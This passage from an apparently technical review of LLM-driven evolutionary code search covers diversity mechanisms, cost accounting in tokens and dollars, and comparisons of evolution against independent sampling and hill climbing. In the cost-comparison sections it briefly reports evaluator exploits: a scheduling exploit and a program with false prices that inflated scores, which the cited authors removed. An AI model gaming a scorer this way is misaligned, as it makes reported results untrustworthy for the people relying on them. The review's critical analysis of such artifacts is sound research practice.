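Grid size also matters, because a program that lands in an empty cell survives whatever its score. Nian and colleagues had a grid of 144 cells on each of three islands, or 432 cells in total, but their longer search had only 300 steps, so it produced fewer programs than there were cells. They call the grid crucial for avoiding local minima (solutions that no small change improves). Their ablation doesn't test this claim, because it varied the structure of the starting program instead of the grid.

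Features of behavior are usually a better choice. For bin packing, the grid could use the average number of bins that still have room and the share of wasted space that lies in small gaps. A rule that packs tightly and a rule that keeps large gaps open would both survive, regardless of how similar their code was. Such features require some knowledge of the task to find and a test run to measure.

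### Rejecting near-duplicates

A search can also compare each proposal with existing candidates and reject close copies. ShinkaEvolve does this before running the proposed program. It embeds the new code and compares the embedding with those of other programs on the same island. If one is very similar, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. If it isn't, ShinkaEvolve discards the proposal and generates another.

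Filtering out duplicates before testing saves the cost of testing them, but not the cost of writing them. Suppose a proposal costs 1 cent to write and 10 cents to test, and 30% of proposals are duplicates. Without the filter, each distinct program costs 11 / 0.7 = 15.7 cents. With it, each costs 1 / 0.7 + 10 = 11.4 cents, plus the cost of the comparison. If tests are nearly free, the filter saves almost nothing.

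The filter can also reject a valuable edit. Many improvements change a single constant, and in a program of 1,000 characters that is an edit distance of 0.001. ShinkaEvolve's second check reduces this risk because the language model can identify small changes that matter. Li and Ramakrishnan compare programs by their syntax trees, which ignore spacing and comments, but this comparison may still treat a program as a copy when only a constant has changed.

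Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to prevent duplicates in *TurboEvolve* by asking the model for several distinct programs in one reply. When a search instead sends the same prompt several times, the model writes each reply without seeing the others, so the replies may be nearly the same. On one mathematical problem where lower scores are better, their method averaged 0.331, compared with 0.347 for separate requests, with about 800 programs tested in each case.

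Yang and colleagues found that the programs in a single reply usually had different code. Of 2,299 pairs, only 1.9% were near-duplicates, defined as an edit distance of at most 0.10. They caution that different code doesn't imply different ideas, and their results on circle packing are consistent with this. When they asked for seven programs at once, the first improved on its parent in 9.1% of cases, and at least one of the seven did so in 32.7%. Seven independent attempts, each as good as the first, would have succeeded 49% of the time. The seven programs did only about as well as four independent attempts would have, because the later ones were either too similar to the earlier ones or weaker than the first.

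### Random immigrants

Random immigrants are new candidates that the search creates without parents. They bring back material that the population has lost, but they use a fixed share of the budget. They are usually much worse than candidates that have been improving for many rounds, so strong selection removes them at once. In a population of 40, the worst candidate wins a tournament of three only if it is drawn all three times, which happens on average once in 64,000 tournaments. Immigrants therefore need protection, such as an island or an empty grid cell.

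Newcomers generated by a language model may not be very random. A model that repeats known materials in 95% of its direct answers will often do the same when it is prompted for a new candidate from scratch. Varying the prompt, as LLEMA does by choosing rules at random, should make the newcomers more useful.

### Several language models

If one model keeps proposing similar ideas, adding other models is an obvious remedy. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer memory. Each search filled a MAP-Elites grid based on two features of a program's behavior, its length multiplied by how long it survived and the share of memory it touched. In 10% of proposals, the model wrote a program from scratch.

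The experiment compared three arrangements with almost the same number of model calls. In the first, one model searched alone with 250 calls per round. In the second, four copies of one model searched separately with 62 calls each. In the third, the four searches used different models: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, every search in a group sent its best program to the others, which used it as an opponent and added it as a new member if its grid cell was empty.

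The mixed group's combined grids covered 80.6% of the cells. One model alone covered 63.0% and four copies of the same model covered 59.0%, so splitting the work among identical models added no variety. In the mixed group, 42% to 48% of the programs the models exchanged landed in an empty cell, compared with 9% among copies of GPT-5.2.

Donaghy and Rastogi also tested the best programs against human-written ones that the search hadn't used. The table gives the percentage of these human-written programs that the best programs beat or tied with.

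| Model | In the mixed group | With three copies of itself | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 76.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.7% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 53.8% | 65.0% |

Every model did best in the mixed group, but diversity may not be the reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 received programs from stronger partners in that group, which could explain its gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the better test because its partners were all weaker. It scored only 2.5 points higher in the mixed group than in a group of its own copies, with standard deviations of about 9 and 11 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

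The published coverage for four copies is also an average over different models, so it doesn't show whether the mixed group covered more than four copies of the best model would have. Equal numbers of calls don't mean equal spending, because the models have different prices.

The results for total quality, the sum of the scores in all occupied cells, are inconsistent. Donaghy and Rastogi report 45.90 for the mixed group, 29.85 for copies and 20.46 for one model, but they write in the caption of their graph of the same quantity that the copies finished highest. The coverage figures are more reliable evidence, and they support the narrower conclusion that different models produce more varied programs.

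### Choosing parents on different test cases

GEPA protects variety through its choice of parents and needs no measure of distance. It records each candidate's score on every test case and keeps those that are best on at least one, leaving out any that another candidate dominates. It then picks parents at random, favoring those that are best on more cases. Suppose three candidates have these scores:

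| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6.5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 6.25 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3.25 |

Selection by average score would favor A and B and probably lose C. GEPA drops B, which is not the best on any case, and picks A three times as often as C. C is poor overall, but something in it works on case 4, and a child might combine that with A's strengths. However, GEPA can lose a good all-round candidate like B.

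GEPA needs a separate score for every case, so all candidates have to run on the same cases. Noise is a greater problem, because a candidate can survive by being best on a single case through luck. If 50 candidates are equally good and luck decides which one is best on each of 100 cases, about 87% of them will be best on at least one, and selection will hardly distinguish between candidates. A candidate that has memorized the answer to a single case also survives, which makes separate test data more important.

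### When diversity wastes the budget

All of these remedies use proposals on candidates other than the current best, which is sometimes a poor use of them. Zhang and colleagues, who found no link between novelty and final results, also found that generations with good candidates in several distant regions were less likely to produce a new best score. This is only a correlation, but it fits their experiment with pairs of models, in which more candidates from the weaker refiner generally meant worse results. Neither finding contradicts DEI's coverage result, because a second model can add variety and still lower the best score if it rarely improves on the parents it is given.

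The number of programs per request shows the same trade-off. On circle packing, Yang and colleagues needed an average of 369 programs to reach a score of 2.635 when they asked for three at a time, and 567 when they asked for seven. After 800 programs, the scores were almost identical. They needed only 212 programs when they adjusted the number per request on each island according to recent progress. If three requests in a row added no new program to the island's grid, they asked for two more programs in each of the next requests. If all three requests each added one, they asked for two fewer.

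The quality of the starting population also affects whether it helps to give each island a different kind of program. Yang and colleagues took programs from earlier searches and either distributed them among islands at random or separated them by kind. With the full collection, the choice made little difference, because the search already had a strong program to refine. When they removed the top 20% of programs, separating them by kind produced better results.

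Variety is therefore most valuable when the best candidate has stopped improving and the alternatives use different methods. In the load-balancing search, a grid based on code length might have preserved the zigzag pattern before it brought any gain, but only by accident and along with many longer and shorter copies of the current best candidate.

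## Whether evolution beats simpler search at equal cost

Populations, islands and archives all use resources that a simpler search could use for more attempts. The simplest alternative is independent sampling, which asks the model for many solutions with no feedback between them and keeps the best. Whether evolution beats independent sampling depends partly on how researchers measure the resources each method uses, and most count proposals.

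### What a proposal costs

The prompt for an independent sample contains only the task description. An evolutionary prompt also contains the parent program, its score and often several other programs, and these programs tend to get longer as the search goes on. Suppose the task description takes 1,000 tokens and each program takes 3,000. An independent sample then uses 4,000 tokens, with 1,000 in the prompt and 3,000 in the output. An evolutionary proposal with five earlier programs in its prompt uses 19,000 tokens, with 16,000 in the prompt and 3,000 in the output. If both methods make the same number of attempts, evolution uses almost five times as many tokens.

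In October 2026, Oved and colleagues at IBM used the logs of 600 runs to measure how many more tokens an evolutionary proposal uses than an independent sample. There were 40 runs for each combination of five tasks and three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). With GPT-5 mini, a proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, and an independent sample used 4,100 to 6,000. On the same task, one evolutionary method used up to 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as another, so comparing two of them at equal numbers of proposals can also be unfair. Counting model calls instead hardly helps, because later calls have longer prompts.

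Total tokens are an imperfect measure too, because companies that sell access to models usually charge several times more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. If a written token costs five times as much, the sample in the example costs as much as 16,000 read tokens and the proposal as much as 31,000. The proposal then costs about twice as much as the sample, although it uses almost five times as many tokens. Comparing total tokens therefore probably exaggerates what evolution costs in money.

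The cost of testing candidates can matter more than the cost of generating them. If a sample costs 1 cent, a proposal costs 6 cents and each test costs $1, the totals are $1.01 and $1.06, so counting proposals is accurate enough. Counting tokens matters most when tests are nearly free.

### The comparison at equal tokens

For each task, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent samples and scored them with the same evaluator used for the evolutionary runs. They removed exploits from both sets of results and divided evolution's best score by sampling's best. A ratio of 1.05 means evolution scored 5% higher. Each range in the table covers the three methods. The last column shows the same comparison with a second model, which was Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two geometry problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest.

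| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Prism | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini and the same number of tokens, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 task-method pairs and was very slightly behind on one. On the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%.

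Oved and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that evolution's advantage is often an artifact of how cost is measured. Measuring cost in tokens instead of proposals lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal proposals. Removing the scheduling exploit, which had made AdaEvolve look five times better than sampling, had a far larger effect.

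A gain of a few percent can be substantial. The best known circle packing scores about 2.636. If evolution came close to that and scored 1.04 times as high as sampling, then sampling reached roughly 2.53. Doubling the number of samples for the last time improved the circle-packing score by 0.00%, so more sampling would probably not have closed the gap.

The study covers only five tasks, and its main model is small. The comparison also stopped when the samples ran out, at 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used. By then, sampling had nearly leveled off on most tasks while evolution was still improving, so a larger budget would favor evolution. But Oved and colleagues also gave evolution an advantage by dividing its tokens among runs in whichever way worked best, which a user could not know beforehand.

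The last column of the table shows how much evolution's advantage over sampling depends on the model. On Cloudcast, evolution barely beat sampling with GPT-5 mini but beat it by more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. We can't infer much about the strongest current models from either result.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

A budget of 8,000 proposals can pay for 40 runs of 200 iterations or for four runs of 2,000. In September 2026, Oved and colleagues studied this choice with the same tasks and methods. From the 40 recorded runs, they calculated the expected best score for every smaller number of runs and iterations. The ranking of the methods often changed with the number of runs, most clearly on Cloudcast (scores multiplied by 1,000):

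| Method | One run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

A method that is better on average can lose to one that varies more when each is run many times and only the best result counts. If method A averages 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and method B averages 97 with a standard deviation of 5, A usually wins with one run each. But the best of 40 normally distributed results averages 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best of 40 runs is about 104 for A and 108 for B.

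But EvoX's rise to first place on Cloudcast probably came from its program with false prices. Without that program, EvoX scored 1.05 times as much as sampling at equal proposals and AdaEvolve scored 1.06 times, so EvoX would move from last to a close second. A smaller reversal on the Heilbronn problem is more trustworthy because its evaluator checks the output properly. AdaEvolve led by about 3% after one run, and EvoX led by 0.7% after 40.

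The study's advice on how to split a budget has similar weaknesses. With about 800 proposals on Prism, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. However, the split hardly mattered for EvoX, whose expected score was 26.254 with one run and 26.256 with 40. AdaEvolve appeared to gain nothing after 40 iterations on transaction scheduling, but its top score there came from the exploit, and no real scheduler could have beaten it.

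Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, studied a related split inside a single run. Their search always edits the best program so far. With a budget of C calls, it runs for T generations of N children each, so

C = T × N

When T is 1, every child is an edit of the initial program and the search gets no feedback. When T equals C, the search makes one long chain of edits. Changing T altered the computation per call by less than 15%, so these comparisons use nearly equal computation.

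With 128 calls and an 8-billion-parameter model, the best split beat a single generation by 0.119 on circle packing and by 0.102 on a problem about spacing points evenly. Scores are scaled so that the best published solution gets 1. The gain shrank where a single generation could already do well. With 512 calls on the point-spacing problem, it was only 0.016 for the same model, but 0.115 for a 14-billion-parameter model. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit of refinement because Xing and colleagues picked the best of all the splits they tried.

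### The network-slicing study

Clearer evidence for evolutionary search comes from mobile networks. A slicing controller repeatedly divides a 5G cell's fixed capacity among services. Some services have a guaranteed speed, and others take what remains. If the signal is too weak to meet a guarantee, the controller should stop wasting capacity on that service until the signal recovers. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) evolved such controllers as short Python programs.

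In the main comparison, four services with guarantees competed for too little capacity. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals, all made with Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompting alone generated 64 programs independently. Evolution generated 16 programs, then made four edits in each of 12 rounds. The table shows average scores on 200 simulated signal patterns not used in the search. In the last column, 0% is the score of a simple rule with fixed thresholds, and 100% is the score of a reference policy that knows the true signal at every moment.

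| Method | Score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 0.158 | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 32.1% |
| Evolution from the fixed-threshold rule | 0.529 | 51.0% |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.613 | 58.9% |
| Evolution from the expert rule | 0.677 | 64.9% |

The best score under evolution kept rising through all 64 proposals, while prompting alone gained little after its first samples. The difference between the first two rows is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

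The researchers gave both methods the same number of proposals but did not match the number of tokens. If an edit used six times as many tokens as a fresh draw, the tokens for one evolutionary run would have been enough for 304 fresh draws instead of 64. The true ratio is probably lower, because each editing prompt contained only one earlier program. Results from prompting alone had nearly stopped improving, so more draws might not have helped much, but nobody tested this.

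The results were similar for a simpler version of the problem with one guaranteed service. None of 144 programs from direct prompting beat a fixed division of the capacity, but an evolved program did. On a real 5G test network with a weak signal, the evolved program gave the remaining traffic 228.6 megabits per second, compared with 158.2 for the fixed division. Each was run only once, for two minutes.

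Part of the gain in the main comparison came from information rather than search. The fixed-threshold rule scores badly, but its code contains the formula that relates signal quality to speed. The task prompt did not include this formula, so evolution from scratch started without it.

A person reading the code could sometimes do better than further search. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found that a coefficient in one evolved controller overestimated the achievable speed by a factor of five. Correcting it raised the controller's score on the search's own test patterns from 0.32 to 0.73. Evolution from the expert rule averaged 0.62 on those patterns.

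### Equal spending on nine mathematical problems

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 per problem on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Setting the budget in dollars accounts for the different prices of input and output tokens. They compared an evolutionary method, ShinkaEvolve, with two baselines. Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs. The first baseline was independent sampling. The second was sequential conditioned sampling, in which the model writes a batch of programs and is then shown a random selection of those that ran successfully before it writes the next batch. This method ignores the programs' scores until the end.

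Gideoni and colleagues report that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and that sequential sampling did so on six. Separating the ties gives a different impression of the first baseline:

| Against ShinkaEvolve | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling lost more often than it won. Showing the model earlier programs seems to help, but choosing those programs by score may add little. However, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and it used a mix of Gemini 2.5 models while both baselines used only the strongest.

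The prompt and the problem formulation affected results more than the choice of search method did. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing score in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

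### Editing only the best program

Even if feedback helps, a search might not need a population. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) keep only the best program so far. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate edits of that program, and the best edit replaces it if it scores at least as high. This is a very simple form of evolution, with a population of one and no crossover.

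The experiment compared hill sampling with repeated edits of the original program, using the same number of model replies for each. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so their token use should be more similar than in the IBM study. Hill sampling clearly did better on circle packing. It also did better on the Erdős minimum-overlap problem, which asks how small the overlap between a function and its complement can be. The methods did equally well on a problem about sums and differences of sets. The best circle packing beat the previous best from published methods by less than a hundred-millionth.

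On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried keeping several top programs, adding random or dissimilar ones, and running separate subpopulations. None of these gave a significant improvement. They ran each method three times and tested most of the additions on one problem, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, studied the same question on a much larger scale. A harness is the code around the model that chooses parents and divides the budget. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million proposals. Their baseline was essentially hill sampling, which they ran 30 or 100 times per combination to measure how much results vary by chance. They ran each of the other harnesses five times.

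The harnesses were ranked by an estimate of how often the best of a harness's five runs would beat the best of five baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 combinations. The top harness, at 91%, edits the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. Even this result was not statistically significant after a correction for testing 30 harnesses. The full OpenEvolve design came last, at 3%.

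Gupta and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of proposals. OpenEvolve's prompts contain extra programs, so it would probably have looked worse at equal numbers of tokens. The results come from three mathematical problems and models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. They don't rule out that islands help elsewhere, such as in the search for new materials, where a benefit was reported.

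### When repeated refinement pays

Refinement helps most when fresh attempts stop improving well below the best possible score but edits to a good program still improve its score. The Heilbronn problem fits this description in several of the studies. On that problem, evolution had its largest lead with GPT-5 mini, and sequential sampling scored 9% higher than independent sampling in the $20 comparison. On Prism, by contrast, fresh samples were as good as anything evolution found with GPT-5 mini.

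Reaching a better program can also take more steps than a small budget allows. On the 11-dimensional version of the touching-spheres problem, independent sampling found an arrangement of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402. AlphaEvolve had already found one of 593, probably with a much larger budget.

Another factor is how often the model starts with the right kind of solution. Suppose 5% of first attempts use a promising method and edits rarely change the method. A single chain then has a 5% chance of starting well, and 20 separate starts have a 64% chance of including at least one that does. Xing and colleagues think this explains why circle packing favored long chains in their experiments, while the point-spacing problem needed more children per generation. They base this on case studies and did not measure the rates directly.

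Refinement also needs reliable scores. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that answer competition mathematics questions through a series of model calls. They chose each method's best program using noisy tests, and accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer worked better. When scores depend mostly on luck, building on the highest-scoring program has little advantage over starting again.

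A user doesn't have to settle all this before starting. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score at the halfway point usually predicted its final rank well. They used recorded runs to simulate a search that starts 12 runs with different harnesses and keeps the best five after a quarter of the iterations, two after half and one after three quarters. The total cost equals that of five full runs:

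(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 5

This schedule averaged 85.75% of the target score, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline. Nearly nine-tenths of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem, so the schedule made almost no difference on the other two problems.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Give every method the same model, task information, starting program and evaluator. If one prompt contains expert hints, all of them should.
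2. Include two baselines: independent sampling and repeated edits of the best program so far.
3. Set one budget that covers failed attempts, retries and tests. Record read, cached and written tokens separately so that others can apply their own prices.
4. Make several runs of each method, and report the typical result as well as the best. Show scores at several budgets and numbers of runs.
5. Run the winners from every method again under the same strict validity check, and score them on new cases if the task has any.
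6. Continue until the curves flatten, or state which methods were still improving when the budget ran out.
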